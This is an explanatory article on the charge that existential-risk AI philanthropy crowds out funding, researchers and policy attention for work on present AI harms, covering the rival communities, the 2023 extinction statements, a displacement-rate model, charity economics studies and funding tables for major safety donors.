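# Does Existential-Risk Philanthropy Crowd Out Work on Present AI Harms?

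## The charge and the two communities it concerns

Existential-risk philanthropy is charitable giving that aims to prevent human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Much of it now concerns artificial intelligence (AI). Donors pay for research on keeping advanced AI under human control and for efforts to persuade governments that such systems could cause a catastrophe. Since about 2022, scholars who study the damage AI already does have argued that this giving draws money, researchers, public attention and lawmakers' time away from their own subject. This would be crowding out, in which resources for one cause fall because resources for another rise.

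The dispute is between two communities with confusingly similar names. The AI ethics community does research and advocacy on present AI harms, meaning the damage deployed systems already do, such as discrimination, exploitative labor, surveillance and fraud, and on who holds power over AI. The AI safety community focuses on keeping advanced AI from causing catastrophe. Some people work in both, and a few institutes try to cover the whole range of concerns, but the two communities have different founders, donors and ways of arguing.

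### AI ethics and its funders

AI ethics grew out of studies of biased systems. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist, arrived at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2015. According to WHYY's *If you have a face, you have a place in the conversation*, she had gone into the field to "build cool future tech" and did not plan to become an activist. The Social Science Research Council recounts that, as a graduate student, she found widespread racial and gender bias in AI services from large technology companies. Malay Mail (2023) credits Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, also a computer scientist, with first documenting racial bias in AI-powered facial recognition.

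Errors of this kind became far more serious once police relied on the software. In the Masters of Scale podcast episode *Dr. Joy Buolamwini wants AI to see everyone*, the host describes a man named Williams who spent 30 hours in a Detroit jail on suspicion of larceny because the software had falsely matched him to surveillance camera images. His was the first known arrest of its kind.

Buolamwini later founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against such harms. The Ford Foundation, a large US charity that funds many other causes, has given the League grants since 2019. In its video *Joy Buolamwini*, the foundation places her in "Public Interest Tech", its name for a community of people who want technology to benefit society as a whole. Ford and the MacArthur Foundation are the best-known present-harms funders, meaning donors whose AI giving focuses mainly on bias, labor, surveillance,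 rights and democracy.

The field soon spread beyond biased software. Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and others wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a widely read critique of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Gebru says that Google fired her over her concerns about such models. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Ford and MacArthur have funded. Its researchers have studied the exploited workers behind AI systems. Meredith Whittaker, now president of the Signal Foundation, left Google in 2019 after clashing with the company over a military AI contract. Her main concern is the power a handful of companies gain from owning the data and computers that AI needs.

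### AI safety, effective altruism and longtermism

AI safety funding comes largely from donors close to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, trace the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. The founders wanted donors to compare charities by lives saved or good done per dollar.

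Longtermism connected that method to AI, which the method alone does not single out. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) defines longtermism as the idea that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate our decisions. Its authors are critics writing for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, and many longtermists would put it more mildly. The reasoning rests on very large numbers, which Émile Torres, a philosopher who left the longtermist movement after years in it, explains in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 conversation with Gebru. One estimate puts the number of people who could live in the reachable universe at 10<sup>58</sup>, while about 1.3 billion people live in multidimensional poverty today. If a donation lowers the chance of extinction by one part in a trillion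 trillion, or 10<sup>-24</sup>, it is worth 10<sup>34</sup> lives in expectation, far more than any program for people now living in poverty could save.

A donor can reach a similar conclusion without such numbers. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg (2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*) that even AI developers see a few-percent chance of AI causing human extinction. If the figure were 3%, the expected death toll among the eight billion people now alive would be 240 million, not counting future generations.

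Either way, the argument requires a reason to think that AI could kill everyone. Nolan and Forlini explain that many effective altruists believe advanced AI may well destroy humanity unless researchers find ways to keep it obedient to human instructions and values. This work is called alignment research. Many effective altruists also expect great benefits from AI, and a good number have taken jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the leading companies.

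The idea took years to gain ground. Gebru recalled that more than a decade before the 2023 conversation, an acquaintance came back from an effective altruism conference and told her that the investor Peter Thiel had told the audience to work on AI above all else. The acquaintance explained that even a tiny chance of a hostile superintelligence outweighed everything else, because so many people could live in the future. Gebru found this ridiculous. She said AI researchers at the time could simply avoid the people who believed it.

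Catastrophic-risk funders are donors whose AI giving aims mainly to prevent extinction or other mass catastrophe. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main backer is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, is another major donor. Sam Bankman-Fried was a third until his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. He was later convicted of fraud. These funders spend much of their money on alignment research, but they also pay for policy work. In 2022, for example, Open Philanthropy's Technology Policy Fellowship placed Max Katz with US Senator Martin Heinrich.

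### How the charge took shape

Gebru made the charge prominently in a 2022 Wired essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, about the movement's influence on what AI researchers work on. According to We Count's summary of the essay, in a Canadian inclusive-design library, that influence has led to a race to develop harmful AI systems. A year later, in the Truthdig conversation, Gebru said that people with these beliefs had moved from the fringe to "the forefront of all of the funding" and that "they're actually preventing me from doing my job in general".

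Two public statements in the spring of 2023 turned one scholar's complaint into a common one. On March 22 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter cited 12 pieces of research, and within days four experts whose work it cited had objected. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Mitchell, who said that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut complained that important risks short of extinction never get "Hollywood-level attention". Her own research dealt with ways in which present-day AI could worsen climate change and the danger of nuclear war, so she objected more to the focus on superhuman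 machines than to the worry about catastrophe. Gebru and her colleagues published their own reply, which asked for attention to synthetic text polluting the information supply, exploited workers, and face recognition that leads to false accusations.

In early May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most eminent AI scientists, left Google to warn about the technology's dangers. In an interview with Fast Company, Meredith Whittaker called the alarm a distraction from more pressing threats. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged readers to recognize when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to attend to today's problems.

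Then, on May 30, the Center for AI Safety released a twenty-two-word statement. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and lists that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) with the editor John Mecklin. More than 350 people signed, including the heads of leading AI companies. Critics focused on the word "priority". Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, pointed out that priorities should be urgent as well as important. They added that if the signatories really thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centers at once. An essayist in Undark took the word as an admission that "money and attention are finite", so that putting speculative risks first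 leaves less for other problems.

The best-known versions of the charge followed within weeks. In Berlin in early June, Whittaker said there was "no evidence" that AI stood on the brink of malevolent superintelligence. She saw an attempt to turn the world's attention from bias, disinformation and surveillance to threats that may never arrive (Meyer 2023, *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized—it’s worse than that*). Elsewhere that month she spoke of an "adrenalizing ghost story" that hijacks attention from the problem regulation needs to solve. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, objected in June that a "sci-fi narrative" distracts people from tractable problems they could start on now. In the headline of an editorial, Nature's editors told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. *Nature and the Machines*, a reply by Price and Connelly (2023), quotes the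 editorial's conclusion that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The editors also argued that such talk suits technology companies and hinders regulation of the harms AI is already causing.

Buolamwini stated the charge most concisely in October 2023, when she wrote that minimizing existing harms by calling hypothetical existential ones more important "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Unlike that summer's complaints about "distraction", her version refers to things that could in principle be counted.

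In a 2024 article in the journal First Monday, Gebru and Torres gave the fullest account of the beliefs behind the funding. They call these beliefs TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these overlapping movements share a vision of a technological utopia. The summary on DAIR's page *The TESCREAL Bundle* traces the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition, and accuses the movement of using the language of safety to "evade accountability" for systems that harm marginalized groups.

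Crowding out is only one part of that paper's argument, which introduces it through the idea of scale. Torres explained in the 2023 conversation that, from a cosmic perspective, the worst disasters of the twentieth century become what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called "mere ripples". Anyone who takes that view will find it easy to dismiss a wrongful arrest or an underpaid data worker. Gebru's example was a CNN interview in which, by her account, Hinton called her concerns about language models minuscule compared with his own.

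In September 2025, Loi and colleagues restated the charge in more measured terms for AlgorithmWatch. They say they take long-term risks seriously and accept that the two kinds of work could in theory inform each other. But they argue that if an expected-value calculation gives full weight to even a 1% chance of affecting countless future generations, no present concern, including human rights, can ever outweigh it. They conclude that "one framework is designed to override the other", and that treating speculative disasters as calculable "redirects attention and resources away from AI's concrete harms today".

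### Four claims about displacement

These statements combine four claims. Any one of them could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

The claim about money is that work on present harms receives less because work on catastrophic risk receives more. Buolamwini's phrase "valuable resources" covers this, as does the Undark essay. Loi and colleagues make a similar claim about funding within AI safety, where research on immediate dangers, such as chatbots that manipulate their users' emotions, may be underfunded when long-term existential risk takes a large part of the alignment budget.

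Gebru's 2022 essay was mainly about researchers. The fear is that grants, fellowships and well-paid jobs steer people with technical skill, whose time is scarce, toward one set of questions. At the end of the Truthdig event, she recommended a Washington Post article on the money that effective altruists were putting into the subject at Stanford. She also complained that scholars on her own side now spend time arguing against longtermism when they would rather work on something else.

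The most common and least precise form of the complaint is that talk of existential risk draws public attention away from present harms. University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* summarizes a paper by academic ethicists who think that technology leaders and other prominent figures, invited by reporters, are "monopolizing global discourse" about AI. Burrell (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future*, draws on Paul Dourish and Genevieve Bell's 2010 argument about an earlier generation of gadgets, that technologists who fix on a future "just around the corner" distract people from the present. Philanthropy's role is uncertain, because a famous scientist or chief executive can get wide press coverage for warnings of extinction without foundation money. Donors are to blame only if at least some of the attention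 comes from groups they support, such as the nonprofits that organized the two statements of 2023.

The claim about policy concerns the time legislators and officials spend on AI and the rules they write. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that talk of existential risk draws attention away from what companies fear. "The thing that really scares these companies is regulation," she said in an interview that the institute excerpted. Loi and colleagues describe a more direct influence on policy. Heinrich, the senator who received the Open Philanthropy fellow in 2022, became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024.

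The same critics make other accusations, whose truth doesn't depend on whether any present-harms group lost a grant. Gebru holds that effective altruist money helped build the companies whose products do harm, and she points to the hundreds of millions of dollars that Anthropic received from Bankman-Fried and others. Bankman-Fried's money was an investment that bought a stake in the company, not a gift. Gebru and Torres also object to attitudes on race and disability that they find in the movement.

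### Others who attack the same target

The ethics scholars make the charge to get more done about present harms, and most of them want stricter regulation of AI companies. Whittaker told the Malay Mail that meaningful rules would come from the people most at risk of harm "building power and making demands". Several people with quite different aims have used similar words.

Some of them run AI companies or used to. Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI developer Cohere, said in June 2023 that debating extinction by a superintelligence was an absurd use of the public's time. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, warned against letting speculative and "somewhat futuristic" predictions crowd out "proximate challenges". Clegg's warning resembles what AI ethicists say, but Meta develops large AI models and would have to obey any strict law that fear of such models produced.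 The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was blunter in a June 2023 essay, where he called the position of those who fear extinction "non-scientific" and warned that the regulation they wanted could create a cartel of approved AI companies. Meyer noted how much this agreed with Whittaker's view, but also that the two disagreed completely on what followed. Andreessen also rejected the concerns about bias and hate speech, and wanted everyone to build AI as fast as possible.

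The Trump administration has taken up the attack on effective altruism to prevent regulation. In November 2025 David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, blamed American distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. He drew on work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has mapped hundreds of existential-risk organizations. In a piece for Freethink, she traced their growth to three donors, Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried. Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, compared with 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and he attributed the gap to "propaganda money". Open Philanthropy responded in a statement to Roytburg that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing AI's risks and realizing its benefits.

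The campaign intensified in September 2026, when the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Nolan and Forlini read these attacks as an attempt to discredit public anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation.

Sacks and the ethics scholars blame some of the same donors for nearly opposite results. Sacks argues that the donors' money has made Americans too worried about AI in general. Gebru, Whittaker and Buolamwini think it has drawn worry toward the wrong dangers, and they want AI companies to face more scrutiny.

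Defenders of catastrophic-risk work reply that society can care about two dangers at once, as Price and Connelly told the editors of *Nature*, and that the two kinds of work draw on different donors. They also argue, as Brauner and Chan (2023) do in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, that each kind of work can help the other, since fixing AI's present problems could make extinction less likely.

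## What must be true for one cause to crowd out another

A complaint about distraction is hard to test until someone names a cause and an effect. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) made one of the few systematic attempts to do this in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They gathered versions of the complaint from the press and blogs, including the *Nature* editorial and remarks by Gebru, and rewrote them as a single argument with numbered premises, which they call the Distraction Argument. They do not claim that any one critic holds every part of it.

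### The Distraction Argument

The first premise attributes four effects to public discussion of existential risk from AI:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in the industry.
2. Technology executives dominate the public debate on AI policy, where they argue for regulating themselves.
3. AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
4. Political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on AI that may exist later.

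The second premise is that a discussion with these effects distracts people from dealing with the harms AI causes today. If both premises are true, discussion of existential risk is a distraction. Swoboda and colleagues think neither premise has much support. For each effect, they ask whether it has happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would take effort away from work on present harms.

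Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that warnings of extinction caused the increase. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and it would also account for the growing alarm. A richer industry could also pay for work on both present and future risks.

Many AI executives signed the 2023 extinction statement, but so did academics, politicians and others who did not share their interest in the outcome. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, usually by playing down risks. Wealth and position therefore seem to explain the prominence of AI executives better than talk of extinction does.

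The paper finds little sign that companies prefer to talk about future harms. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, its chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. That same year, whistleblowers at OpenAI alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about risks. The paper interprets this as OpenAI wanting less discussion of any kind of harm. These two anecdotes are weak evidence, and neither involves a company deciding which risks to emphasize in public.

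For lawmakers, the paper cites California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems in 2024 but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses. The veto is weaker evidence than it looks, because California's legislature had already spent time passing the catastrophic-risk bill.

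Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise. They argue that attention and resources are "not always zero-sum", and that concern about one AI risk may draw attention to others. They accept that some priorities conflict. For example, someone worried about bias might want companies to remove toxic material from their training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this would achieve nothing. They conclude that claims of distraction are "largely unsupported", which does not rule out some distraction.

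None of the paper's four effects involves a donor, a grant or a researcher's choice of subject, so someone could reject all four and still believe that foundations had moved money from one cause to the other.

The paper's evidence that present harms have kept their share of attention comes largely from one blog post, published in December 2023, which it cites three times. The post is the source for the suggestion that concern about existential risk can raise attention to other risks, for the search trends, and for the observation that AI ethics organizations continued to receive funding. The paper's other evidence is mainly the California bills and the Biden order. The post's writer considered each piece of evidence in the post weak on its own. The post also appeared less than seven months after the extinction statement, too soon for many multi-year grants to have run out.

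One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which is a party to the dispute because it published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. He and four of the others have posts at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the other two teach philosophy in Poland and the Netherlands. Swoboda and colleagues have since published the paper in a peer-reviewed journal, *Ethics and Information Technology*. Readers can check the reasoning themselves, but Uuk's affiliation is worth knowing because the conclusions rest on little data.

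### The displacement rate

Even good data on trends would not show whether one cause crowds out another, because a cause can grow and still lose money to another. Suppose funding for present harms rises from $100 million to $150 million in a year, but would have reached $170 million if catastrophic-risk giving had stayed flat. Present-harms groups have then lost $20 million, although their budgets grew by half. Actual funding should therefore be compared with the counterfactual, meaning what these groups would have received if donors had not given the extra catastrophic-risk money.

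The displacement rate, *d*, expresses this loss per dollar. It is the fall in present-harms funding, measured against the counterfactual, divided by the rise in catastrophic-risk funding that caused it:

*d* = fall in present-harms funding ÷ rise in catastrophic-risk funding

If *d* is 1, every new dollar for catastrophic-risk work costs present-harms work a dollar. This would happen if a foundation had a fixed sum for AI and moved part of it from one kind of work to the other. If *d* is 0, present-harms groups receive what they would have received anyway, and the new money comes from elsewhere, such as a donor's investments or giving to global health. A negative *d* means crowding in. At a *d* of −0.1, each new dollar for catastrophic-risk work brings in ten cents for present harms. This might happen if warnings of extinction persuaded foundations that AI in general deserves their money,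 or led foundations that disagree to give more to present-harms work. The same ratio can describe the other channels, with researchers' hours, news stories or committee hearings in place of dollars.

Only changes that the new money caused count toward *d*, which makes *d* hard to measure. ChatGPT probably made donors of every kind more interested in AI. If funding for both causes rose after its release, an observer could easily mistake the effect of this wider interest for crowding in, and might miss that the new money had reduced funding for the other cause.

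Displacement is also different from opportunity cost, which is the good that the same money could have done elsewhere, whether or not it would have gone there. If Moskovitz gives alignment research $50 million that he would otherwise have left invested, present-harms groups lose nothing, so *d* is 0. A critic can still object that the $50 million would have done more good if it had paid for audits of police software, but nobody can settle that objection by tracing where the money came from.

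Even if *d* were 1, so that present-harms work lost a dollar for every dollar given to existential-risk work, whether the gift was a mistake would depend on how much good each dollar did in either place. There is also still an opportunity cost when a gift crowds in other donations. If Moskovitz's gift led other donors to give $5 million to present-harms groups, those groups would be better off than if he had given nothing, but far worse off than if he had given them the $50 million.

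Buolamwini's complaint about a shift in resources is about displacement, because it assumes the money was previously going elsewhere. Many other complaints about the size of AI safety budgets are about opportunity cost, meaning that the money could be better spent elsewhere. The common reply that the two communities have different donors, if true, answers Buolamwini's complaint but not the ones about opportunity cost.

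A low *d* should not reassure anyone too quickly. Suppose annual catastrophic-risk giving rises by $649 million, from $351 million to $1 billion, figures that come from funding estimates discussed later. For comparison, ten US foundations announced Humanity AI in October 2025, pledging $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year, to shape AI's effects on people and communities.

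| Displacement rate | Change in annual present-harms funding | Compared with Humanity AI's yearly average |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | Gain of about $32 million | About a third |
| 0 | None | None |
| 0.05 | Loss of about $32 million | About a third |
| 0.15 | Loss of about $97 million | Nearly all of it |
| 1 | Loss of $649 million | About six and a half times as much |

Even when two pools of money barely compete, the smaller one can be badly hurt. At a rate of 0.15, defenders of catastrophic-risk giving could truthfully say that 85 cents of each new dollar took nothing from present-harms work, but present-harms groups would still have lost almost as much as ten foundations had jointly provided.

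This is because the two funding pools differ in size. Present-harms work loses a share of its funding equal to *d* times the rise in catastrophic-risk giving, divided by the funding it would otherwise have had. When that rise is several times the size of the present-harms pool, even a small *d* produces a large loss. The effect is much weaker in the other direction. If present-harms giving rose by $100 million and displaced catastrophic-risk giving at the same rate of 0.15, catastrophic-risk work would lose $15 million out of $1 billion, which its grantees might not notice.

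### What happens when a new cause appeals to donors

It therefore matters a good deal whether *d* is closer to 0 or to 0.15. Economists have tried to measure similar rates for ordinary charity, and they have long argued over whether people set aside a fixed amount for giving.

*Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?* (Deryugina and Marx, 2020) examined giving after tornadoes, which create a sudden need in a small area without changing much for people elsewhere in the state. The study matched US tax records for 2002 to 2017, grouped by ZIP code, with the 327 tornadoes that killed at least one person in those years. It focused on households in the same state as a tornado but more than 20 miles from its path, because a direct hit could change people's incomes as well as their generosity.

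Those households increased their total charitable giving by about $2.2 million for each death. If they had only moved money from one charity to another, the total would not have changed. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about half its size, but it is evidence against the idea that households give a fixed total to charity. Similarly, nearly 80% of US households in a survey that Deryugina and Marx cite reported that giving after disasters had not affected their other giving, though some may have been reluctant to admit that it had.

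The study then tested whether charities in the donors' own areas lost income and found no significant fall. A working-paper version by Deryugina and Marx rules out substitution rates above 0.16, which is strong evidence against a rate anywhere near 1. But in the AI example, a rate of 0.15 would fall within that limit and still cost present-harms groups $97 million. The test also covers only charities near the donors, so it would miss the loss if a family in Alabama gave to tornado victims and skipped its usual gift to a cancer charity in New York.

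*Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2017) uses records of the date and recipient of each gift that 107,559 British donors made from special giving accounts between June 2009 and July 2014. The gifts went to more than 80,000 charities. In those years the Disasters Emergency Committee, which represents thirteen large relief charities, launched six national appeals. The paper compares donations in the twenty weeks after each appeal with donations at other times.

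Gifts to the thirteen relief charities jumped and remained above normal for about ten weeks. Surprisingly, income at all the other charities also rose in the first five weeks. It then fell below normal, and over the full twenty weeks it was unchanged, because donors had brought some of their other gifts forward. The first five weeks alone would therefore have shown crowding in, and the next five alone would have shown crowding out.

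These donors may still have regarded the causes as rivals. In the published version, Scharf and colleagues (2022) fit the results to a model of "warm glow", the economists' term for the satisfaction people get from giving. The model can reproduce the pattern only if warm glow from one charity can replace warm glow from another. The rivalry was hidden because the donors gave more in total. If they had been unable to give more, some other charity would presumably have lost donations.

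A German experiment did find that one charity's fundraising gains came partly at the expense of similar charities and projects. Adena and Hager (2024), in *Does Online Fundraising Increase Charitable Giving?*, randomly divided nearly 7,700 postal codes into areas where Facebook users saw fundraising videos for Save the Children and areas where they did not. The campaign ran for two weeks in November 2017, and the researchers counted donations through the end of December. Save the Children received roughly €129 a day per million inhabitants in the areas without the videos, and about €17.65 more in the areas with them. Adena and Hager conclude that people's charitable budgets may be less flexible than earlier work, including the tornado study, had suggested.

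The random assignment makes this good evidence that the campaign itself caused the losses. The result may differ from those of the other two studies because the campaign advertised a familiar charity rather than reporting a new emergency. The similarity of the causes may also matter. Adena and Hager looked for losses among charities that resembled Save the Children, where a donor might well feel that a gift to one made a gift to another unnecessary. The British study pooled every charity outside the appeal, so losses at a few similar charities could have gone unnoticed among thousands of others.

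Very different causes can also compete for donations. Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues, in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, found that in the six weeks after a foreign disaster, donations to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9% while political donations fell by 18.8%. This does not mean the displacement rate, *d*, was about a half, because *d* compares dollars with dollars and these figures are percentages of two different totals. Six weeks is also a short window, given how much the British results changed after the fifth week.

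A review that Deryugina and Marx quote calls the evidence on whether people have a fixed budget for altruism "decidedly mixed", though many laboratory experiments have found that giving to one charity reduces giving to others. Among household donors, complete displacement looks unlikely, but modest displacement seems plausible, particularly between causes that look similar. Whether AI safety and AI ethics look similar depends on the donor. A foundation officer with a program on "technology and society" might regard them as alternatives, while a donor who gives to prevent extinction might weigh AI safety against pandemic preparedness and never consider work on facial recognition.

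### Why foundations differ from households

Most of the money in this dispute comes from foundations and very rich individuals, and findings about households are a poor guide to how these donors behave. A family moved by a disaster can give more by spending less on something else, but the board of an endowed foundation usually sets its annual giving budget in advance. US law requires most private foundations to pay out at least roughly 5% of their assets each year, and many plan their budgets around that minimum. Once the budget is fixed, a new grant has to replace another, now or in a later year.

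The British donor account is the closest thing to a foundation in these studies. Its holders cannot withdraw money, so whatever they put in must eventually go to charity. But they can add money whenever they like, which a foundation's program officer cannot do.

A fixed budget does not mean that *d* equals 1. If Ford made a $10 million grant for research on AI catastrophes, the money might come from its AI program, its arts program or next year's budget, and only a cut to the AI program would directly reduce funding for work on present harms. Some donors also don't have fixed budgets. Moskovitz and Tallinn are living donors with large fortunes who could increase their total giving in any year, so they resemble the tornado donors more than an endowed foundation does.

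For the field as a whole, *d* is an average over donors in very different positions. Suppose that $60 million of the $649 million increase came from foundations that would otherwise have spent it on present harms, and the rest came from people who would never have done so. If nobody else changed their giving in response, *d* would be about 0.09, and the decisions of two or three boards would have determined it. Individual differences can average out in a study of 100,000 donors, but not in one of a few dozen large funders.

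Funders also watch one another more closely than households do. A foundation may leave a subject because a richer one has arrived, enter it because a respected one has made it look serious, or increase its grants because it dislikes what the newcomer is funding. Such reactions could make *d* positive or negative even if no money moved from one cause to the other, and they can take years to have their full effect. The British donors had evened out their giving within twenty weeks, but some foundations need longer than that to approve a single grant.

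## How much money goes to each kind of work

Nobody keeps complete accounts of either kind of giving, and the figures donors publish measure different things. A pledge is a promise to give a certain sum, and donors often make one before choosing recipients. A commitment is a grant a donor has approved for a particular group, which may receive the money over several years. Spending is the money the group has used. Most figures for catastrophic-risk work are commitments, whereas the best-known figure for present harms, Humanity AI's $500 million, is a pledge. Anyone who treats both as spending could easily overestimate how much money present-harms groups have.

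### Catastrophic-risk giving

Coefficient Giving provides more than half of this money. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 (Coefficient Giving, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

These sums cover technical research on AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting the groups that employ them). Coefficient also has an AI policy team. Its description of the totals doesn't mention policy grants, so they may not be included. Coefficient counts biosecurity separately, at $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026.

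Much larger grants explain part of the jump. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient has ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Some of these grants will take years to spend. Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to receive $68 million over three. The word "commit" suggests that Coefficient counts the whole Epoch grant in 2026, but Epoch will have an average of only about $23 million a year to spend from it.

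Outsiders can check these figures only in part. Manifund, a platform that also makes grants, compiled its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) using Coefficient's public grants database. For 2025, the database lists $324.3 million from a fund for AI and $85.0 million from a second fund named for global catastrophic risks in general. Manifund's total for the two, $409 million, is more than the $351 million that Coefficient itself reports for its three AI programs.

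The database is far behind for 2026. On November 1 it listed about $287 million from the two funds together, less than Coefficient says it committed in August. It omitted the grants to Resolution and Redwood, as well as $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. These three total at least $240 million, nearly half of the roughly $527 million in identifiable grants.

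Coefficient also invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, and expects to have invested several hundred million dollars this way by the end of 2027. By default, it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it can fund AI policy work without a financial interest in the companies that policy would affect. An investment in an AI security company could therefore be counted as AI safety in one set of accounts and as malaria prevention in another.

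The table shows what the other funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. Coefficient's figures are its own, and the rest come from Manifund, which describes them as "often best guesses based on public info".

| Funder | Where the money comes from | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
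| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit's own funds | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors in several countries | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | Several donors, including Tallinn and Moskovitz | None | $45 million |
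| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
| Four smaller funders | Various | $7 million | $33 million |
| Total | | About $510 million | About $1.85 billion |

Both totals count some money more than once. Coefficient gives to BlueDot Impact, one of the four smaller funders, which makes grants of its own. The Long-Term Future Fund, which is closing, put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Manifund thinks this double counting hardly affects the overall picture, which seems right because Coefficient gives far more than anyone else.

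The OpenAI Foundation's entry is a bigger problem. Manifund's $250 million is an estimate for the whole year. The foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by November it had not published a list of them. The program also covers AI's effect on young people, which is closer to a present harm than to a catastrophe. Without this entry, the 2026 total falls to about $1.6 billion.

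The other forecasts also changed substantially within a few months. In summer 2026 the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecast $350 million from Longview. It got this figure by doubling the half-year increase in the total on Longview's website, which had risen from $89 million to $266 million. By November the forecast had fallen to $200 million. Over the same period the forecast for the Survival and Flourishing Fund rose from $30 million to $64 million.

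That fund has the longest run of yearly totals after Coefficient's: $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024, $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026. Tallinn gave $34.1 million of the main 2026 round and Moskovitz gave $29.0 million, so nearly all of the growth came from Moskovitz, who was already the field's largest donor. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classifies the fund's 89 recipients for 2025 by the work described on their websites, and assigns 86% of the money, or about $30 million, to AI and the rest to other causes.

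The Future of Life Institute doesn't appear in Manifund's table. Most of its wealth came from one cryptocurrency donation, worth about $665 million when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, made it in 2021. The institute can spend a gift like that over decades, so it doesn't belong to any single year, and adding all of it to the 2025 total would more than double that total. Leaving it out, however, would omit one of the largest gifts anyone has made to the field.

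### Why published totals range from $330 million to $5.9 billion

The smallest totals still cited are old. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly history of this funding by Campos and Schiff, reports that Open Philanthropy had given the field $330 million by 2023. The Longterm Wiki, which lists the organization under its new name, still gives its AI safety total as $336 million and the share of all its grants as about 12%. But the same page puts all its grants at more than $4 billion as of June 2025, which would make the share only about 8%. The 12% would fit an overall total of $2.8 billion, so the AI figure probably dates from several years before the $4 billion figure.

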